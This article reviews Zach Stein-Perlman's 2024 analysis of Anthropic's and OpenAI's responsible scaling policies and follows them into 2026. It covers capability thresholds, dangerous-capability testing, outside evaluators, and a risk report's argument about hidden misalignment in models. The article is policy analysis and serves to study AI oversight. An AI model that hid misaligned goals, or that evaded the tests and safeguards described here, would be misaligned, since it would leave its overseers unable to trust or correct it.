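# Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 review of AI companies' responsible scaling policies

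## The post and the idea of a responsible scaling policy

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and applying safeguards based on the results. "Scaling" means training larger models with more computing power. Anthropic issued the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, though each used a different name for its policy. On 4 November 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed all three in *The current state of RSPs*. He found the policies' danger levels imprecise or very high, and the promised safeguards vague.

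Stein-Perlman wrote the review for his website, AI Lab Watch, and posted copies on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. He fairly described it as a "reference post" with no new facts and almost no new analysis, since most of it quotes the three policies, with a line or two of verdict under each. The post covers what the companies had put in writing by the autumn of 2024, but gives only a few lines to whether they kept to it: a sentence on OpenAI, which in his view had struggled to carry out its policy but was "mostly on track now", and a footnote on outside testing and promised audits.

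Stein-Perlman (2024) announced AI Lab Watch in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* on 30 April 2024, describing it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He scored leading AI companies against a list he had drawn up of things they could do to make their work safer. He redid the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, but wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 and now describes himself on his forum profile as researching donation opportunities. Larger organisations also publish scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight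 companies in its December 2025 index, with safety frameworks among the categories. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the index gave few grades above a C.

The post drew little notice. LessWrong's listing for November 2024 shows it with 23 points and two comments, a reader's question about OpenAI's thresholds and Stein-Perlman's answer. A link that Stein-Perlman posted two days later, to Anthropic's sketches of future safety arguments, reached 96 points and 35 comments. On the EA Forum, where Stein-Perlman's launch of AI Lab Watch had received 128 points, the review got 19 points and one comment, a summary generated by the forum's software. There had been a livelier argument a year earlier over whether companies should have such policies at all. LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of posts on the subject, lists a qualified defence by the researcher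 Paul Christiano with 220 points and Simeon Campos's attack, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, with 123.

### How such a policy works

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy in which a developer states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections. The developer also states the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models, or training stronger ones, until its protections improve.

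The company first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold. It then tests for signs of that ability with dangerous-capability evaluations, which it repeats as its models improve. The tests must give warning with some margin before the threshold, since a model still in training may become more capable before the results are in. The company also says in advance what safeguards a model beyond the threshold needs. If those safeguards are not ready when the warning comes, it must hold back the release or stop training until they are.

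Anthropic's policy of October 2024, as Stein-Perlman summarises it, is an example. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic promised to test for this at least every six months. If, for example, novices working with the model complete steps in making a pathogen that novices with only a search engine cannot, Anthropic must treat the model as one that may have crossed the threshold. It then needs safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run with every restriction removed. It must restrict deployment if it lacks the safeguards against misuse, and pause training if it lacks those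 against theft.

Stein-Perlman liked the basic idea because it requires less agreement than most safety proposals do. Someone who expects AI to help build weapons within a year and someone who thinks it never will can both sign the rule in the example. The sceptic expects the rule to impose no burden because the tests will never come back positive, while the worried party gets a commitment before there is a product launch to argue over. However, a danger that the company's tests miss triggers no response, so the policy depends heavily on the tests.

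Stein-Perlman writes that even when people agree on which abilities are dangerous, it is hard to design great tests for them in advance, and hard to determine which safety practices are necessary and which would be enough. The companies have therefore written their thresholds only in general terms. To make "significantly assist" testable, a company would have to say how many novices it will recruit, what task it will give them, and how much better the group with the model must do to count as significantly assisted. It would also have to say how many successful attacks on its safeguards are too many. None of the three companies had specified these details in its policy.

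### The LeCun test

Stein-Perlman uses a thought experiment called the LeCun test to show why the missing detail matters. He quotes it unchanged from Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, an essay of 3 September 2024 on what an AI developer would have to get right for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, was giving his own opinion, not company policy. The test is named after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk from AI. Bowman imagines that another developer adopts a copy of Anthropic's RSP as binding policy and puts "someone who thinks that AGI safety concerns are mostly bullshit" in charge of it (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). If the policy is well written, outsiders should still expect the developer to behave safely, or at least to fail in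 a way that everyone can see and hold it to account for. Bowman compares this to a common standard in computer security, which gives a firm some real protection even if the firm thinks nobody will ever attack it.

Stein-Perlman quotes a clause from Anthropic's policy about releasing models with dangerous knowledge. Before releasing one, Anthropic promises to have testers attack its protections and to show that people with "realistic" access and resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" extract information that "greatly" increases their ability to cause catastrophe. If the sceptic were in charge, he could hire two testers for a week and call that realistic. If one of them got through on only some attempts, he could say that the tester had not done so consistently. If the information was already in a textbook, he could say that it did not greatly increase anyone's ability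 to cause catastrophe. He could defend each of these decisions from the wording of the clause, and people outside the company might never learn that he had made them. The clause therefore neither ensures safe behaviour nor makes failure visible. The promise to test every six months holds up a little better because a date is hard to reinterpret, but the sceptic could still run weak tests on time.

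Stein-Perlman concludes that nobody knows how to write an RSP that passes the LeCun test unless it is extremely conservative. For example, a company could promise to train nothing more capable than its present model until an outside body had approved its safeguards, which would leave the sceptic little room to reinterpret the promise. But the company might then pause for years over a danger that never appears, and Bowman thinks a clearly unwarranted pause would do huge damage, including to the company's credibility.

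He also thought that vague commitments build little trust and give other companies a poor model, but that commitments made too detailed too early may tie the company to the wrong work, because nobody yet knows where the important risks will turn up. Bowman did not expect this to get easier. For models approaching human-level autonomy, he thought a company could not set detailed criteria beforehand and would instead have to write a safety case, a report giving evidence that a particular system is safe in particular circumstances. Someone then has to judge the report, and the LeCun test becomes harder to pass if the sceptic is the judge.

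Stein-Perlman does not prove that a better policy is impossible, and "nobody knows how" is compatible with someone finding out later. The claim seems right to careful readers on all sides as a description of the policies that existed in November 2024, since both critics and defenders of RSPs complained of loose wording.

### Outside evaluators

He tentatively suggests bringing in outsiders as a remedy, to test the models or to audit the policy and how the company carries it out. This would mainly help with the second half of the LeCun test. An auditor could report that the company had interpreted a vague clause in a self-serving way, but could not make the clause precise.

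By Stein-Perlman's account, no company had yet adopted a strong version of outside model evaluation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sometimes let outside evaluators try a model before release. The evaluators mostly did not get deep enough access to do good work, and they had no advance permission to publish their findings. Sometimes they did not have time to finish before the model came out. OpenAI and Anthropic had also each promised some form of outside review of their own compliance.

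Depth of access matters because a company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and often adds filters on top. An evaluator who tests only the finished product learns how well these safeguards work, not what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole the weights. Earlier in 2024, Stein-Perlman had the impression that Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, only this limited access. The ban on publishing means that an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company, which may or may not act on it, but cannot tell the public. Stein-Perlman had been pressing the point since at least May 2024, when he posted "AI companies aren't really using external evaluators", which drew 88 points on the EA Forum, far more than the review did.

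### Objections to the idea itself

Stein-Perlman closes with a seven-item reading list. In a footnote, he explains that it contains no strong criticism of RSPs as an idea because he had never read any he thought was great. He adds that he believes the existing policies are inadequate.

The works on his list are friendly to the idea but not complacent. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented RSPs as a first step that companies could take by themselves. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano supports RSPs partly because he thinks they would help governments regulate well, but he also thinks the risk is large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. The sharpest criticism is in Habryka and Greenblatt's dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), where one of them grants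 that something like an RSP could be great but says that Anthropic's "doesn't really have any teeth".

The list omits Simeon Campos's October 2023 attack on RSPs. Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, compared RSPs with the way other dangerous industries manage risk. He complained mainly that the companies never say how much risk they are prepared to accept. They describe an ability and promise to react to it, but an ability is only a sign of risk. For example, a policy might be triggered when most people with a life sciences degree could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Without a stated limit on risk, such as a given chance of killing a given share of humanity, there is no way to tell whether it would be acceptable if a tenth of them could. The American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below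 one in 10,000 years. Campos also objected that the companies had no systematic procedure for finding risks they had not thought of. Finally, he criticized a clause, which METR allowed for and Anthropic adopted in weakened form, that lets a company set its limits aside if it believes less careful rivals are pulling ahead. He argued that this clause undoes the commitment because every company believes it is the careful one.

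A later critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, extends this to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of April 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long pessimistic about advanced AI, published it in a series that does not represent the views of the institute as a whole. Collman, Rogero and Brewer found that none of the five companies estimates the total risk it is running or has a process for doing so. The companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard only against those. They also tend to treat a test result as the limit of what a model can do, when a failed test shows only that the testers did not get the model to do it.

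Collman and colleagues' best example concerns persuasion. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that the dangers it doesn't test for pose no substantial risk, but in the same policy it left out highly persuasive AI on the ground that the subject was not yet well enough understood. They are right that these conflict, because not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. They also noticed that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and a company that cannot afford to stop has a strong reason to interpret its test results favorably.

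How much these objections count against the idea of RSPs depends on whether anyone can put useful numbers on the risk. Nuclear engineers can, because they understand reactors and how they fail, but Campos says the uncertainty about a large AI model is far greater. He asked forecasters and researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's next danger level would cause human extinction, and reports answers from above 1% to 5%. An informal poll like this is weak evidence of the actual risk, though it suggests how little they had to base an estimate on. Collman and colleagues reply that a company should publish its guess anyway, with the uncertainty attached, so that others can dispute it. This argument has some merit, because a company that privately thinks the risk is 5% can now publish the same policy as one that thinks it is negligible.

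But requiring a numerical estimate does not pass the LeCun test either, because the sceptic would simply write down a very small number. Campos seems to have seen this problem, because he wanted the estimates to come from forecasters and risk experts who were chosen by an independent body, had no conflicts of interest and used a public method. He and Stein-Perlman start from different views of RSPs, but both broadly want someone outside the company who can check on it.

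## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy was less than three weeks old when Stein-Perlman reviewed it. It had replaced the original September 2023 version on 15 October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a more detailed post by Stein-Perlman from that month, describes the changes. Anthropic has revised the policy seven times since. In February 2026 it dropped the central promise of the earlier versions, to train and release dangerous models only once it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

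### Thresholds and standards in October 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has two capability thresholds. The first, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, triggers a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of the model's weights. Together these standards make up AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the highest set of safeguards Anthropic had defined. The second threshold, for AI research, triggers only the Security Standard. A model crosses it if it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected to need more safeguards by the time a model crossed this threshold, including security that could stop a state from stealing the weights and a strong case that the model was not pursuing misaligned goals. It put off specifying either until its models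 could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Stein-Perlman judged the thresholds imprecise and the standards abstract, and the policy's text supports his judgment. Anthropic admits in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific CBRN threshold. It kept a list of the particular abilities that worried it, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so outsiders could not hold the company to it. The Deployment Standard has a clause on testers attacking the model's protections, but in another footnote Anthropic declines to specify how many hours the testers get, what access they have or what counts as a pass.

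The Security Standard is more specific about which attackers Anthropic should be able to keep out. It covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten private groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected the standard to require 5–10% of its staff. This was a modest requirement, since Stein-Perlman noted that the company had put the figure at around 8% that May.

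Stein-Perlman's main concern was that Anthropic had written neither the safeguards for ASL-4 nor the thresholds that would trigger them. ASL-3 deals with amateurs and with thieves without state backing. Anything more dangerous would fall under ASL-4, which he thought would be much more important.

### The AI research threshold in numbers

Anthropic did set a numerical threshold for dramatic acceleration. It is met if the company observes or projects that the effective compute of the world's most capable model will grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth a further 3-fold. Multiplied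 together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, or a little over 1,200-fold in two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that AI research would have to go much more than twice as fast to reach this. His point holds if computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year. Algorithms and later improvements normally contribute 2.8 × 3, or 8.4-fold. At double speed they would contribute 8.4 × 8.4, or about 71-fold, making the total only a quarter of the required 1,200. To reach 1,200, they would have to contribute 1,200 ÷ 4.2, or nearly 300-fold. That is about 8.4 to the power of 2.7, so researchers would have to fit 2.7 years of such progress into one.

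The inputs are also uncertain. The 3-fold figure is an informal estimate that Stein-Perlman suspected was too high. If the true figure were 2, the threshold would fall from about 1,000-fold to about 550-fold. Nobody measures effective compute directly, so a company has to infer it from noisy benchmark scores. By the time a company has observed a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in a year, progress will be faster than that. Anthropic's wording allows for projections, which helps with the delay but makes the finding depend on a forecast, as it did two years later when the company crossed its threshold.

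### What the wording left open

Stein-Perlman's November review says Anthropic promised to test at least every six months. This overstates the commitment, as his October post shows. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model had gained fourfold in effective compute, or six months' worth of later improvements, since its last full assessment, and to run another if it had. If Anthropic checked five and a half months after a full assessment and again at seven and a half, the next full assessment would start more than six months after the last one without breaking any rule. The 2023 policy had required testing every three months.

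An Anthropic employee replied that the complaint made no sense because the policy already called for a full assessment every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention and invited the employee to say so outright. He was mostly annoyed that he could not write "Anthropic has clearly committed to X" when comparing companies, and that the wording would fail the LeCun test.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Anthropic informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes,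 before it deploys a model, but does not need their approval. Where the policy is ambiguous, the officer or the chief executive decides what it means. Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside auditing instead.

A commenter from Anthropic answered that no third party could currently do such an audit and called it "a fabricated option". Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic could give METR better access before release and let it publish what it found. Someone from METR acknowledged that it was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice, but said the companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. METR seems to have been right, because it carried out a deep assessment of Anthropic in 2026, once the company gave it access.

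A new footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 policy had allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the footnote was fine, but wanted Anthropic to promise a much stronger public warning, for example by publishing the number of deaths a year it expected to cause.

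SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, was more critical. According to a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, one of its staff called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. Someone who replied there agreed that the AI research threshold was much higher and the Deployment Standard somewhat weaker, but did not agree that Anthropic had weakened the Security Standard. They also agreed that the new policy was vaguer, but said the old one had never really had precisely defined thresholds and safeguards either. The old text contained more specifics, but they were less firm than they looked.

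Stein-Perlman at first complained that the new Security Standard was too vague for his comfort, but he changed his mind after reading the replies. He still wished that companies could sensibly promise particular safeguards in advance, but accepted that doing so could commit them to the wrong work, as his November review also warns. He now thought it better to commit to a process for choosing safeguards. Anthropic had only a weak version of this, and he added that a strong version needs external auditing.

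### Compliance

Stein-Perlman's most serious accusation of 2024, that Anthropic had quietly downgraded its autonomy threshold to a warning, turned out to be wrong. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached that threshold if it succeeded at more than 50% of a certain kind of task. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic described success on five such tasks as a "yellow line", an early warning set below the real threshold. Stein-Perlman took this to mean that the threshold had been downgraded, and wrote that he would have called it a lie if the Anthropic staff he talked to had not seemed genuinely confused.

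Another commenter compared the documents and concluded that the five tasks were a sample and the threshold applied to the whole class, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The sample gave poor early warning, however, because a model that succeeds at exactly half of such tasks would pass two or fewer out of five about half the time. Anthropic partly made up for this by counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries. Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected the claim everywhere he could remember making it.

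Anthropic had found lapses of its own. In the public log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four from the first year:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
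- In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the promised safety margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

Anthropic said that all four posed minimal risk and that it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. The delay probably endangered nobody. The weak testing technique matters more, because it could have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote that it believed there was a low risk of substantial under-elicitation, meaning tests that fall well short of a model's real ability. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, since Anthropic had written in its own report on Claude 3 that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" the model. An employee then said, more carefully, that the shortfall was significant but the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have put it over. Stein-Perlman had already accepted that much. Anthropic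 dealt with the late evaluation and the missing buffer largely by relaxing the rules, extending the interval to six months and dropping the numerical margin.

In October 2024 Anthropic also promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. The promise is still in the current policy, but as of May 2026 the public log had no entry for such a review. Anthropic may have commissioned one privately, since it never promised to publish the result, but in that case the public has gained nothing from it.

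The dispute over ASL-4 concerned another early promise, that Anthropic would define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In October 2024, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suspected that the company had dropped this promise, though the changelog did not mention it. Anthropic did not say so until 31 March 2025, when it wrote in version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in levels, so it made more sense to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That argument is reasonable, and version 2.1 did add a higher CBRN threshold for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. But for five months outsiders could not tell whether the promise still held.

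On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard. The 2024 text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, whereas version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is plausible for amateur weapon-makers, but a single insider who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

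### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. Anthropic (2026) said in the announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

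The main change was to what Anthropic promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which keeps the structure of 3.0, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. On the more demanding industry recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others.

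Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, so a chief executive who did not want to delay could nearly always say that the evidence was unclear.

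The argument about competitors has some force, but the 2024 footnote already accounted for it by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if less careful companies caught up. To use that exception, Anthropic had to admit that it was doing so and explain why. Anthropic has now made the exception the normal rule before needing it, since the new policy says that the situation it guards against "has not yet arisen". Campos objected to such clauses because every company believes it is the careful one, and his objection applies more strongly to the new policy than to the one he was criticizing.

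In return, the company publishes more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which must assess the danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments", and publicly grades its progress on them. Some governance rules are also stricter. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewer.

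In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, cautiously welcomed the rewrite. Its researchers valued the extra transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Honesty is an advantage, but it does not help much with the LeCun test, because a company can honestly report that it is going ahead.

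### The policy in autumn 2026

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in November, reworked the AI research threshold. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows 9-fold in a year grows 81-fold instead, which squares the yearly growth factor as the 2024 policy did. A constant or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

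Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was an early test of the new system. Its section on misaligned models contains a long argument made up of separate claims, for example that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and that, if it existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

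The section on AI research caused more disagreement. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

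METR also published a broader study on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the study that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Outsiders cannot easily check either conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

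On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document describing the model's tests, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

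The policy's strictest rules apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. These rules include the promises to delay and the requirement for a full outside review when a report is heavily redacted. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, it is unclear whether any of these rules apply yet. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

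The policy lists substantial projects that Anthropic plans to carry out at this point, but none of them requires the company to stop. Anthropic will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic declared that goal complete in October, nearly three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

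However, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral and argues for a law that would limit the speed of AI development across the industry. He still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop development altogether. Anthropic's 2024 policy went further, committing the company to pause training as well if it could not protect the model weights.

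## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and this version was still in force when Stein-Perlman reviewed it eleven months later. In April 2025 the company replaced it with a second version, which fixed some of the faults he had found but not others. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity.

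### The December 2023 rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In each category OpenAI rates a model Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. For the rating without safeguards, it also tests versions of the model that it has trained for the misuse in question, to get close to the worst case.

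If a model is rated High or above without safeguards, OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model's weights. With safeguards in place, OpenAI may release a model rated Medium or below in every category, and may keep developing one rated High or below. For example, a model that could help someone who has taken one undergraduate biology course make a biological weapon would be rated High. OpenAI could keep training it, but could release it only once safeguards had lowered its rating to Medium.

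A Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly to a Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, who make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The leadership can also decide without consulting the group.

### How high the thresholds were

Stein-Perlman judged the thresholds very high and quoted the two for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it can, without human help, find valuable attacks on well-defended targets and show that they work, or if it can carry out such an operation from start to finish given a detailed strategy. It reaches Critical if it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

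He was right about these two. A model that let thousands of moderately skilled people break into well-defended systems could still be rated Medium if each of them had to help it along the way, and OpenAI could then release it with no safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised a similar case in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023) and thought such a release would at least call for caution. The first route to Critical is even stranger, because a single program that the model could not break would keep it below the threshold. OpenAI set the threshold there because one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, but a model could make that possible long before it could break every program.

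The objection applies less well to the other categories. OpenAI's High threshold for CBRN weapons is close to the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which Stein-Perlman called imprecise but not high. For persuasion, a model is rated High if it is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lowered some thresholds and raised others. It replaces "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a model can now be High if it automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman still found the Critical threshold extremely high and pointed out that AI might massively help human attackers before it automated their work.

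By contrast, the Critical thresholds for AI research and biology rose. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed. In 2025 it had to be a superhuman research scientist, or make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A model that could help anyone at all make a known biological or chemical weapon was Critical in 2023 but only High in 2025.

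OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it reasoned that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive".

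OpenAI's models approached the cybersecurity thresholds sooner than "very high" might suggest. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. By then, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High.

### The comparison with Anthropic

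Ben Smith, a reader on LessWrong, questioned Stein-Perlman's verdict by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI research. At OpenAI, a model was High in autonomy if it could carry out an open-ended, novel machine-learning task that would be a significant step towards models improving themselves. Smith thought Anthropic's threshold was closer to OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI also had to do more once a model reached its threshold, since it could not release a High model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic only had to protect the weights.

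Stein-Perlman replied that he had meant the High threshold for cybersecurity and the Critical thresholds for cybersecurity, CBRN and persuasion. He agreed that the Critical threshold for autonomy did not seem so high. He said he had not intended a comparison with Anthropic, because most of what mattered in its policy would come at ASL-4, which was still undefined and where one could think of the thresholds as "infinitely high". Smith was right about autonomy, and Stein-Perlman should have specified in the post which categories he meant.

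Another reader made a broader complaint in May 2024, after Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's policy promising and OpenAI's unpromising. The reader argued that OpenAI had at least given its best guess about how to handle the most dangerous models, whereas Anthropic had left that part blank. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic's rules for ASL-3 were reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds and commitments were not. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting the gap and for applying its rules to internal use. But he agreed that if Anthropic filled the gap with a high threshold or poor commitments, its policy would be at least as bad as OpenAI's. The reader's complaint looks stronger now because Anthropic has since given up its promise to define the next level in advance.

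Mowshowitz was "less down" on OpenAI's framework than Stein-Perlman. In *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), he wrote that he appreciated how concrete it was and that it would be pretty good if OpenAI followed its spirit, but he doubted that OpenAI would. The company had promised to test its models each time effective compute doubled, compared with every fourfold increase at Anthropic. By the estimates he cited, that could mean four to eight rounds of testing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and even four seemed unlikely to him.

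### What counts as a safeguard

Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's promise about safeguards was barely more specific than a promise to release models only if they were safe. OpenAI listed possible safeguards, such as refusals, limiting access to trusted users and removing material from the training data, but did not specify how well any of them must work. Stein-Perlman asked how robust the refusals would have to be and how OpenAI would tell whether they were robust enough.

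The complaint is mostly right but slightly overstated, because OpenAI had partly answered the second question. It would repeat its tests on the model with safeguards in place, again looking for the worst known case, and the result would have to be Medium or below. But this measures only safeguards that change what the model does. If OpenAI restricted a dangerous model to trusted customers, the model would score the same on the tests, and someone would have to judge whether the restriction was enough. Even with refusals, the result depends on how hard the testers try to get around them. OpenAI's illustrative scorecard has an X in place of nearly every number.

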